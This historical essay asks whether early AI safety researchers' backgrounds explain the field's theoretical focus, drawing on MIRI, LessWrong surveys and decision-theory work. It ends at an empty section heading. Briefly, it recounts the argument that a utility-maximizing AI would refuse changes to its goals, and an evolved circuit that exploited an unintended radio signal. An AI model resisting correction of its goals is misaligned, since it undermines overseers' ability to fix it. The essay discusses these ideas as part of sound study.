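# Whether the mathematical and rationalist backgrounds of early AI safety researchers explain its focus on theory

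## The explanation and how it can be tested

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. In the 2010s, most of the AI field was training neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Much of AI safety research instead consisted of proofs and philosophical arguments about idealized reasoners that nobody could build, written by a small group of people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans. Many of them came from mathematics, philosophy or software, and many had met through online discussion of how to reason well. The obvious explanation is that these backgrounds led them to focus on theory.

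Much of the work came out of three places. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, opened in 2009 around Yudkowsky's essays, and its readers came to call themselves rationalists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it did related work there until it closed in 2024.

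### What "theory-first" meant

Theory-first research prioritizes mathematical and conceptual work on safe AI over experiments on existing systems. *MIRI's Approach* (Nate Soares, 2015) contains a good example of the kind of question studied in this research: what program would you write if you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, and wanted the universe to contain as much diamond as possible?

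With that much computing power, some tasks become easy in principle. One is earning a high score from an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answer they predict will score highest. The program needs only the score, so it can ignore what goes on inside a hypothesis. Diamond comes with no score, so the program has to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares argued that nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power. The question calls for definitions and proofs,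 and more data would not settle it.

In one machine learning experiment, by comparison, a person watches pairs of short clips of a simulated agent moving and picks the better clip each time. A neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent then trains to get high scores from that network. Researchers find out whether this works by running it. *Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), a history by the researcher Richard Ngo, recounts how this method began with simple behaviours in toy environments and was later used to train chatbots.

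The diamond problem also assumes the agent framing, in which a powerful AI is best analysed as an agent choosing actions to maximize a utility function. Soares sketched a system that models the world, predicts what would follow from each of its possible plans, and carries out a plan whose outcome it ranks highly. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*) over possible futures *w*, where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of a future given the action and U(*w*) is the value the agent puts on that future. This framing raises mathematical problems, such as what P should be for an agent that is unsure about the results of its own calculations, and what happens to U when the agent's picture of the world changes. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealized agent should reason, decide and trust its own successors, grew out of questions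 like these. But the framing does not force anyone to do theory, since the system in the clips is also an agent.

### The supply explanation

According to the supply explanation, the work was theoretical because the people available had theoretical skills. The strong version is that skills decided the agenda, so the same people would have run experiments from the start if they had arrived with doctorates in machine learning, whatever they believed about superintelligence. The weak version is that researchers identified problems worth solving based on their beliefs about AI, and their skills influenced which of those problems they chose.

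Insiders have said something close to this. In a comment on John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI had supported criticized the institute for a bias left by its founders, too little engagement with earlier research, and "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". The same commenter still considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach. MIRI's habits could have shaped its choice of problems and the choice could still have been good, so evidence for the supply explanation is not evidence that the research was mistaken.

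Wentworth's replies suggest how researchers' skills could shape what they work on without anyone noticing. In his view, people usually start making progress on a hard problem by seeing an analogy with something they already know and borrowing its tools, which is why he hoped to recruit physicists with a great deal of applied mathematics. If that is right, nobody has to decide in favour of theory, because a logician will see the part of the problem that looks like logic.

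The way MIRI chose its problems gives some support to the weak form of the explanation. Soares listed three criteria: a problem had to be open to productive mathematical research immediately, unlikely to be solved in the course of ordinary AI research, and too critical to hand over to a machine. Researchers' skills can affect the first criterion, because they help determine which problems those researchers can work on productively. The second pushes towards theory for a different reason, which is that ordinary AI researchers might eventually address most questions that suit a machine learning experiment. An experimenter who took this criterion seriously could also have ended up doing mathematics.

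### The rivals

The main rival is the demand explanation, in which leaders first decided that theory was needed and then recruited people who could do it. The leaders did have arguments for theory. Soares wrote that trial and error would not be enough for a machine smarter than its designers. He illustrated this with a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead of generating a signal, one of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio reception. Soares concluded that, besides testing, designers needed to understand why a search process would find good solutions and not bad ones.

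There was also a historical argument for starting with theory. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play perfect chess given unlimited time, almost half a century before a practical program beat the world champion. Soares added that the founders of DeepMind, the AI company, had counted co-founder Shane Legg's completion of a theoretical thesis among four signs that the time was right for practical work on general AI. Some people who could do more than theory also thought that theory should come before building. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a measured case for this in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), writing that basic science might give engineers a language for stating guarantees about a system, or help them design better tests.

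None of these arguments depends on which researchers were available. But people are good at finding arguments for what they already do. Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI selected researchers for proficiency in mathematics and computer science. By then the institute had already drawn up plans to recruit competition mathematicians (in 2012) and held a series of research workshops (in 2013), so his statement is too late to establish whether the arguments or the recruiting came first.

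The agent framing alone could have produced much of the focus on theory, since it turns a worry about AI into problems in logic and decision theory. People outside machine learning could dispute that framing. Holden Karnofsky, a charity analyst who later directed Open Philanthropy's grants, complained that MIRI paid too little attention to the chance that advanced AI would work as a tool and not as an agent, as Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026), the opening post of the same history.

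Alternatively, early researchers may have focused on theory because they had nothing to experiment on. Soares pointed out that no smarter-than-human machines existed, and the rapid rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began only in 2012. This explanation is reasonable for the years before 2012 but weaker afterwards, because the human-feedback experiments started with toy environments and did not require a superintelligence. People disagree about whether results on weak systems apply to strong ones, and their views on this are again beliefs about AI.

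Money also favored theory at first. A mathematician needs little beyond a salary, while a machine learning researcher also needs computers and could earn far more in industry than a small charity could pay. Later grants favored machine learning. Ngo reports that Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and the AI company OpenAI $30 million. Ngo, who works on agent foundations and acknowledges having a stake in the question, argues that this allocation shaped what people now mean by "AI alignment". These grants came too late to explain why the field began with theory, but they may help explain why theory's share of it shrank.

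### Telling them apart

Several of these explanations can be true together. Supply and demand are especially hard to separate, because a belief about AI can itself cause the recruiting. If the heads of an institute become convinced that only theory will help, they may recruit mathematicians to work on it. The new staff would then be doing what they were trained to do, but their training wouldn't explain why the institute chose theory, because the belief led to both the agenda and the hiring. Supply may later help sustain the agenda, as the staff choose problems they can solve and publish results that attract more people like themselves.

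The order of events helps to show whether skills or beliefs led early AI safety researchers to theory. So do cases where a researcher's skills suited one kind of work but their beliefs favored another. The fact that theorists did theory doesn't help, because it fits both explanations.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | The agenda changes when people with other skills arrive; people with the same beliefs divide by training | Newcomers from machine learning take up agent foundations, or mathematicians turn to experiments |
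| Demand | The call for mathematicians comes before the mathematicians | Leaders begin to argue for theory only once they have a theoretical staff |
| Agent framing | People divide by whether they accept the framing, whatever their training | People who reject the framing choose the same problems anyway |
| Lack of systems | Theorists and experimenters alike turn to experiments as systems improve | Theorists stay with theory long after capable systems exist |
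| Money | The mix of work follows the grants | The work changes first and the grants follow |

The weak form of the supply explanation makes a milder prediction than the one in the table. It predicts that newcomers will add problems suited to their skills, while the old problems will stay on the list and some researchers will still defend them.

The general turn towards machine learning is less useful as a test than it looks, because three rows of the table predict a turn towards experiments, and better systems, new money and new people all arrived within about four years. Deep learning took off in 2012, Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015, and by 2016 machine learning researchers were holding a workshop on AI safety at one of their main conferences.

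People who moved between theoretical and empirical work are more informative. Paul Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and wrote several papers in agent foundations, then went to OpenAI and worked on learning from human feedback. Ngo attributes this move to Christiano coming to think that AI might arrive through methods much like the existing ones, with no new insight into the nature of intelligence. Ngo himself moved in the opposite direction, from research engineering through philosophy and AI governance to agent foundations, without a strong mathematical background. In both cases the change in work followed a change of mind rather than new training, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the explanation. But two unusually adaptable people are weak evidence about a whole field, and most people do not retrain when their opinions change.

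### Selection effects

Selection effects can also mislead anyone who reasons from a community to the staff it supplies. A selection effect arises when the people who get through a filter differ from the people who went in. In an invented example, a forum has 1,000 readers who worry about AI, and 100 of them are strong mathematicians. When an institute that publishes theory invites applications, 40 of the mathematicians and 60 of the other 900 readers apply. The institute hires 8 of the 40 mathematicians and 2 of the 60 others.

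Mathematicians now make up 80 per cent of the staff and 10 per cent of the readership. They were six times as likely as other readers to apply, and six times as likely to be hired if they did. These multiply to give a 36-fold advantage, which turns odds of 1 to 9 among the readers into 4 to 1 among the staff.

Looking only at the staff would badly overstate how mathematical the community was. The readership alone can't show that the supply of candidates didn't matter, because an institute can hire only from the people who apply. Applications are also an imperfect measure of that supply, because the institute's published theory influenced who applied.

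Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the 900 other readers have training in machine learning. If they apply at the same rate as the rest of the 900, two of them apply. If the institute gives each the same one-in-five chance it gives mathematicians, the probability that it hires neither is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. An institute with no machine learning researchers on its staff may therefore have turned them away, or it may have had very few applications from them.

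The second possibility is plausible for the real institutes. *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), a memoir by a machine learning researcher, describes a profession that mostly did not want to hear about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, all played it down at first. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began to speak out in 2013, many colleagues in machine learning dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI. Given these attitudes, even an eager employer would have had few candidates. A purely theoretical agenda may also have put off some of those few.

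### Who counts as a machine learning expert

Machine learning expertise means graduate training, publications or paid research in machine learning. Paid research counts even without a degree. General programming skill and software engineering jobs at technology companies do not count, nor does a doctorate in logic or theoretical computer science unless the research was on machine learning. A person who writes about idealized agents and starts training neural networks four years later counts as having this expertise only from the later date.

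The rule is strict because many people interested in AI were programmers, and counting all of them would make the early field look far better prepared for experiments than it was. But a good programmer with some mathematics could learn the methods, so the count includes only people who could have started experiments immediately and leaves out those who might have learned to do so if someone had asked them.

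## The readers of LessWrong, 2006–2012

Before LessWrong existed, the Singularity Institute had trouble finding people to do its research. Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. In an interview published in 2011, he described "a few years of beating my head against the wall" trying to get others involved. He then decided to explain everything a person would need to know to follow the argument.

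From August 2007 to May 2009, Yudkowsky explained his ideas in daily posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. By his own count, he drew about a quarter of a million page views a month. When LessWrong split off from that blog, he moved his old posts there to give the new site some content. Readers came to call the collected posts the Sequences. Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, later wrote that Yudkowsky had spent several years on the blogs and a planned book "in part to recruit a more substantial team".

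So the research problem came before the readers, as the demand explanation predicts. But an author who writes for anyone willing to read has little control over who does, and those readers could still have shaped the work.

### What the essays taught

Much of the material was about probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

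Suppose a sealed box is as likely as not to contain a diamond, and that 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp, against 20 per cent of empty ones. If the box has a stamp, the probability of a diamond rises from 50 per cent to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 per cent. Yudkowsky used boxes and diamonds to make a further point about honest reasoning. A salesman hired to sell a box starts by writing "this box contains the diamond" at the bottom of the page and then fills the page with arguments. Those arguments cannot make the last line any more likely to be true, because the salesman would have written it whatever was in the box. (Anyone who holds the strong supply explanation is accusing Yudkowsky's own institute of this mistake.)

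Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability, which Yudkowsky took from Solomonoff induction. This method gives more weight to simpler programs, as in Soares's picture-box example. The third ingredient was the expected utility formula, which the agent in Soares's sketch uses to choose its action. Yudkowsky said in the interview that the three "between them will get you quite a long way" towards a theory of rationality. He pointed out that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had combined them to define an ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run.

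A reader who had absorbed all this already had most of the agent framing, and the danger of AI followed fairly directly from it. Yudkowsky asked his audience to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die. An AI that maximizes a utility function would likewise refuse to let that function change. Since human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, there was no reason to expect that the function would be one people liked.

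Turning the Gandhi story into a proof was harder, and Yudkowsky was working on this at the time. An AI that rewrites itself would need to establish that it can trust whatever its new version proves. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. A consistent proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, or that those of a successor using the same system are. The problem was attractive to a mathematically minded reader because it was short to state, seemed important, and required no equipment.

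### What they said about neural networks

Someone could finish the Sequences knowing how to update a probability but not how to train a model. Yudkowsky did discuss neural networks, most directly in an essay that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dates to 17 November 2008. He complained that people outside the field kept asking whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules), as if those were the only two choices.

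Yudkowsky explained correctly how a neural network learns. A method called backpropagation calculates how much a small change in the strength of each connection would change the error in the output. The program then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. He granted that this turned out to "work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems", but he objected to how enthusiasts had marketed it. They had presented networks as a rebellion against logic and "left out the math", when a network was only "a system with continuous parameters and differentiable behavior traveling up a performance gradient".

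He also thought that the rival approach, traditional logic-based systems, would fall short of general intelligence even with a computer the size of the moon. But he did not count the failure of logic in favour of networks, which had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years. He added, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." He did say "Give me a break" about people who still sold networks as the new revolution.

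He admired AI that its builders understood. He praised a running robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation. He also praised Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, because "they can be proven correct from the axioms of probability theory".

In the same essay, Yudkowsky argued for starting on theory early. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1957, and Yudkowsky dated backpropagation to 1974. In hindsight, he would have guessed that getting from one to the other took a few hours, or three days at most. If something that obvious took 17 years, a theory of Friendly AI might take decades, so nobody could safely put off the work until AI was close. This argument doesn't depend on who was available to do the work, though it assumes that safety needs a mathematical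 theory.

Readers still disagree about what Yudkowsky thought of neural networks. Some say that he was mocking how they were advertised, that his real objection was that nobody could see inside a network well enough to make it safe, and that he misjudged how soon networks would succeed. Others say his essays of those years plainly predicted that general AI would come from a design its makers understood or from a close copy of the brain. Either way, a young person who took the essays as career advice had no reason to study deep learning. Most AI researchers would have given the same advice in 2008, when a leading neural network group had little to show beyond winning contests in recognizing handwritten digits.

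Yudkowsky wasn't steering people away from statistics, though. In January 2010, when readers asked what he had been reading, he recommended *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard graduate textbook on machine learning, and said it was written by people who really understood their subject.

### Who was reading

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry has been raised as a young scientist and investigates magic by experiment. It became one of the main ways people found the community. In the 2011 survey of LessWrong readers, 18 per cent said the novel had brought them to the site. *2014 Survey Results* gives a figure of 26 per cent for that year. It also reports that 897 respondents had read all of the novel published by then, while 427 had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. The novel required no mathematics,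 so there is no obvious reason it would have brought in mathematicians in particular.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who posted on the site as Yvain, ran the surveys and asked respondents for their profession. About two fifths were students, so many gave the field they were studying.

| Year | Respondents | Practical programming | Academic computer science | Mathematics | AI | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
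| 2011 | 1,090 | 366 (34%), academics included | (in the previous column) | 15 (1%) | 43 (4%) | 39 (4%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 344 (29%) | 72 (6%) | 109 (9%) | 39 (3%) | 36 (3%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 505 (31%) | 107 (7%) | 139 (8%) | 47 (3%) | 41 (3%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 477 (32%) | 106 (7%) | 121 (8%) | 42 (3%) | 36 (2%) |

The number of mathematicians reported for 2011 is probably too low. The site is unlikely to have gained almost a hundred of them in a year, and Alexander's report for 2011 also lists 174 people in the "hard sciences", a category many mathematicians may have chosen. From 2012 the categories are consistent and the shares hardly change.

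People chose whether to answer the survey, which limits what can be concluded from the figures. In 2012 about half of the respondents had never commented on the site. Another reader had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had commented at all, so most of the active members are missing. Alexander knew people who had more or less built their lives around the community and never filled in the survey. The results changed little from year to year, which is some reassurance, but they would be consistently wrong if the same sort of person skipped the survey every year.

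Still, the gap between programmers and mathematicians is too wide to be explained by who happened to answer the survey. There were 3.2 practical programmers for each mathematician in 2012 and 3.9 in 2014. If an institute had picked ten people at random from the 600 respondents in 2012 who fall into the table's five fields, it could have expected about six programmers, two mathematicians, one academic computer scientist and one person from AI or philosophy. It would have picked six or more mathematicians about once in 250 tries. So if a staff drawn from these readers was mostly mathematical, the make-up of the readership can't be the whole reason. Either the institute favored mathematicians or mathematicians were more likely to apply.

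AI specialists were much scarcer. A random ten from the same 600 would have included nobody from AI about half the time. Even fewer readers were machine learning experts, because the AI category, with 39 people, covered every kind of AI and included students as well as researchers. When Alexander asked in 2012 which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, only 160 people, or 13 per cent, chose unfriendly AI. If AI specialists chose it at the same rate as everyone else, about five did, along with some 15 mathematicians and 46 programmers. Five is a guess, since people who work on AI may worry about it more or less than others do. Either way, an employer looking for machine learning researchers among these readers would have had few to choose from.

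Job titles may also understate the readers' mathematical talent. In 2012, 175 people, more than the number of mathematicians, said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. In 2014, the 395 people who reported a score on the older version of the SAT, the American college entrance test, averaged 1,471 out of 1,600. Nobody checked these answers, but many of the programmers could probably have learned to do theory. They could probably have learned machine learning too, so we can't tell from their ability which of the two they would end up doing.

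### The few who might change career

The average reader may be a poor guide to who would join a research institute, because the readers willing to give up a career for a research problem might be far more mathematical than the rest. The surveys do show that commitment was rare. In 2014 at least three quarters of the 1,011 people who answered the question had given nothing to MIRI or to its offshoot, a training organization called the Center for Applied Rationality. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave MIRI's mission an average of 3.9 and its effectiveness 3.2. These ratings are favorable, but they don't suggest that most readers were ready to leave their jobs.

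On the 2012 figures, there would be as many mathematicians as programmers among the recruits if a mathematician were 3.2 times as likely as a programmer to apply and get in. For mathematicians to outnumber programmers four to one, the factor would have to be almost 13. A factor of 3.2 is easy to imagine, given what the essays were about, but a factor of almost 13 probably requires an employer who prefers mathematicians.

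In the January 2010 answers, Yudkowsky wondered whether his writing was attracting people with minds like his own, "very reflective, very analytic" and with "mysterious trouble executing and getting things done". If so, the essays selected for people who like to think about a problem at length, and perhaps against people who like to build something and see if it runs.

The institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), used its own visiting fellows programme to turn readers into researchers. An early notice on the site, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, offered a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area with a chance of staying on. In the summer of 2009 fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards. That December Anna Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, invited more readers to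 come at any time of year. She asked applicants for little more than a résumé and a few sentences on why they were interested, and encouraged the hesitant to apply anyway.

*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the LessWrong copy of the notice, gives a fair idea of what a newcomer would have done. Its list of projects begins with research on decision theory, anthropic inference (what a person can conclude from the fact that they exist to observe anything) and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The second project is editing and publicizing a website about the future.

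The word "non-dangerous" matters because, according to Shulman, Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish work that might help someone build a general AI. Shulman named secrecy and recruiting among the institute's big problems. An institute with that fear has a reason to give its visitors decision theory rather than learning algorithms, whatever their skills. It will also have trouble attracting machine learning researchers, who make their names by publishing.

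Salamon wrote that the experience "felt like I was learning to think". Others found that they lacked skills they needed. An 18-year-old who had just dropped out of high school replied to her notice, having "never realized that people were actually working on these problems". The teenager asked what skills to acquire, and said that they read fast and remembered a lot but rarely understood the mathematics, "which is currently very limiting". Someone who already thinks mathematics is the entry requirement will either learn it or give up, and in both cases the next group of applicants will be more mathematical than the readership.

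Established academics tended to keep using the methods they already knew. James Miller, an economist who had read most of Yudkowsky's writings, began a book on the singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people will transform the world, and started using material from the Sequences at the end of his game theory classes. The mathematician John Baez, who conducted the interview published in 2011, had followed Yudkowsky's work for some time and was looking for a new direction after a career in pure mathematics and quantum gravity. Baez said afterwards that the conversation had helped him decide against the usual kind of environmentalism. He would do something new, "but since I've spent 40 years getting good at math, it should involve math". Baez did not take up AI safety, but he describes the weak supply explanation from his own experience. An argument can persuade someone to work on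 a new subject, but their training determines what kind of work they do.

In a discussion of the institute's strategy around 2011, a reader complained that years of blogging "hasn't returned even a single full-time FAI [Friendly AI] researcher". Shulman did not dispute the count. He replied that more and more very talented people from mathematics and computer science were getting interested, and that a number of them had started doctorates in AI. He said they lacked a core team and a research programme to join. He thought that with plenty of money the institute could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He named a doctorate from a top AI or computer science department and exceptional results in mathematics contests as signs of competence.

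This weakens the strong supply explanation, because some of the most committed readers were getting AI training on their own initiative, and at least one person at the institute counted it as a qualification. It also weakens a simple version of the demand explanation, because Shulman's list didn't call only for mathematicians. However, those students would take years to finish, and Shulman described the institute they might have joined as having no PhDs on its staff and few ties to universities.

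In the meantime, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who had trained for mathematics competitions, did most of the research on Friendly AI. Working with a notebook, they would propose ideas and find the flaws in them for two or three hours, have lunch, and do the same again, after which Yudkowsky needed a day off.

Yudkowsky did not think he was especially well equipped for this. He had been a mathematical prodigy as a child, but he told Baez in the interview that by a real mathematician's standard he knew practically no advanced mathematics, and that he had watched Herreshoff prove in 30 seconds something he had spent an hour failing to prove. When Baez asked why he wanted to study more mathematics, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy." He planned to finish the book, spend at least a year learning mathematics, and then work on the decision theory of agents that can rewrite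 themselves. Yudkowsky, at least, took up the problem before he had the training it seemed to require.

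## Philosophers and programmers working on decision theory, 2005–2014

Decision theory asks how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Yudkowsky had been working on his own version since about 2005, and by 2010 others were working on decision theory too, including a cryptographer and a Google employee. In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute approached AI risk mainly through philosophical argument. Most of these people were not mathematicians, so mathematical training cannot be the main reason they chose theory.

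### The workshop and the mailing list

The Singularity Institute held a decision theory workshop in March 2010. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher, Stuart Armstrong and Anna Salamon among those who attended, with about a dozen others present for some of the discussions. A mailing list grew out of the workshop and was still running four years later. By MIRI's account, much of the recent progress came from that list, mostly from people outside the institute: Dai, Armstrong, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov.

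Dai had a degree in computer science and worked as a computer engineer. He wrote Crypto++, a library of encryption code, and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. Slepnev worked at Google. Armstrong was a mathematician, and his entry in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists his papers on the geometry of curved spaces. Nesov's training and job are unclear.

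Drescher is the most interesting case because he had worked on machines that learn. His book *Made-Up Minds* draws on Jean Piaget's account of how children develop to describe how a program could form concepts that nobody had built into it. It counts as a machine learning publication, although the method had little in common with the neural networks of the 2010s. In 2006 he published *Good and Real*, a work of philosophy that tries to derive the golden rule from puzzles in decision theory. A month before the workshop, he criticized Yudkowsky's theory in a LessWrong post that drew 140 comments.

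Leaving out Nesov, these people were a mathematician, an AI researcher, two people from the software industry and a self-taught writer. The mix looks more like LessWrong's readership, where practical programmers far outnumbered mathematicians, than like a mathematics department. One possible reason is that nobody had to hire them, since staying on a mailing list depends only on a member's own interest. Five people are too few to prove this, but they show that a group could produce theory without an employer selecting for mathematics.

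### Newcomb's problem

Much of the discussion concerned variations on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

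In evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If you take only that box, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you take both, the opaque box is full only if the predictor was wrong, so you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. The theory therefore favours taking only the opaque box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

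Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your choice. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so you gain $1,000 by taking both, whatever *p* is. Many philosophers accept this argument and say that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Yudkowsky and his correspondents wanted an agent that would get the million. Evidential decision theory does this, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a throat disease and a taste for chewing gum, and gum itself is harmless. Wanting gum and chewing it is evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential agent refuses the gum, even though refusing does nothing to prevent the disease. Yudkowsky's proposal, timeless decision theory, tells the agent to choose as if it were settling the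 result of a calculation that may be running in more than one place. The predictor in effect ran the same calculation to make its forecast, so the agent takes one box. The agent also chews the gum, because whether it has the gene doesn't depend on that calculation.

Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, goes further. An ordinary agent updates its probabilities on what it observes, then picks the best action. An updateless agent picks a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe, and judges the policy by the probabilities it had before observing anything. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the sum of P(*w*) × U(*w*, π) over possible worlds *w*, where U(*w*, π) is the value of what happens in *w* to an agent that follows π. For example, suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000,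 but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you know the coin came up tails, paying only loses you $100. But judged by the probabilities before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays.

These puzzles seem less fanciful when the agent is a computer program, because other people can copy it, read its code and run it to see what it will do. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to say what "if I had chosen otherwise" means for a program, whose output is as fixed as the answer to a sum. That question calls for philosophy and logic. A software engineer might find it natural to treat an agent as code that runs in several places, but writing encryption software or working at Google doesn't require answering that question.

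### Programs that reason about each other

Some of this work became mathematics. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied two programs that can read each other's source code before playing a game in which each either cooperates or defects. The programs do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. The paper describes the game as analogous to Newcomb's problem and refers readers to Drescher for the philosophical background.

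Game theorists had studied players as programs since the 1980s, so the idea did not come from the mailing list. Their standard solution was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It can't be exploited, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code. Having each program simulate the other doesn't help, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

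Barasz and colleagues instead used a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if P is provable then P is true, and the proof system can prove this guarantee by examining the code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such a guarantee can also prove P itself, so each program finds a proof of P and cooperates. The same theorem was an obstacle to self-trust in Yudkowsky's work on self-rewriting AI.

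The paper credits this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. A weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, when it could safely defect. The paper's improved version, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Two of the paper's authors wrote software that checked the results.

Slepnev, who worked in the software industry, supplied a central theorem using a branch of logic that software jobs rarely require. His job doesn't show what he had studied, and he may well have known a lot of mathematics before he joined the list. But the people who wrote the checking software could have done only programming if they had preferred it, and in this project they used the software to support the theory.

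### Why people with other skills chose theory

Dai could program, and Slepnev very likely could too, which counts against the simplest form of the supply explanation, that these people did theory because they could not program. A better form is that they lacked machine learning expertise. Drescher is the exception, because he had published on machine learning and chose to work on Newcomb's problem anyway, but he is only one person and had turned to philosophy before the workshop.

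The terms on which people worked also favored theory. In 2011 MIRI planned for its researchers and research associates to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory. Associates received no salary, though the institute might pay their travel costs when they presented relevant work at a conference. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* promised fellows room, board and airfare but no other stipend. A programmer with a good salary would have had to give it up to become a fellow, but could join a mailing list and think about Newcomb's problem in the evenings. Small machine learning experiments were also possible on a home computer, so these terms explain why the work was part-time better than they explain why it was theoretical.

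Slepnev described his own reasons in a 2026 comment on Ngo's history of agent foundations. He is identifiable because the commenter, an early contributor to the field, mentioned that the cooperation paper cites them for its main result. He wrote that agent foundations has little connection to the alignment of the AIs that people are now building, and called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy". He said that whether it deserves money or prestige was a question for someone else, and that he just loved doing it.

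In the same discussion a former research associate, evidently also Slepnev, recalled joining the institute in the hope of doing the mathematics of decision theory. He found less mathematics he liked there than he had expected. He also received a great many emails about saving the world, which he tried to follow on top of his work at Google until they overwhelmed him, and he left the programme later that year. He was recalling this well over a decade later, but his account is more believable because it doesn't flatter him or the institute.

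It also suggests that enjoyment can matter more than skill or strategy. Volunteers work on what they like, so people who liked other things had no reason to stay on a decision theory list. Another LessWrong contributor admitted that they found the subject unattractive and might be underrating its importance for that reason. Taste could also bias people towards a subject.

Beliefs about AI also influenced which topics people chose. Around the same time, a contributor who had been working on decision theory reported having mostly stopped, because the results seemed to help people building an unfriendly AI as much as people building a Friendly one. The contributor could see no safe topics except ethics and the methods of philosophy itself. Someone who chose topics by skill alone would have had no reason to stop, and this person's fears led even further away from experiments.

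MIRI's list of what it had published before 2013 also fits poorly with the view that the field's focus on theory came from mathematicians. It consists of a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI*, some philosophical writing on timeless decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. The list leaves out most of the work on updateless decision theory, which the institute hosted but did not regard as its own. The early work was already theoretical when little of it was mathematical, and participants at a decision theory workshop in September 2013 were still trying to formalize parts of updateless decision theory.

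### Hiring in a philosophy faculty

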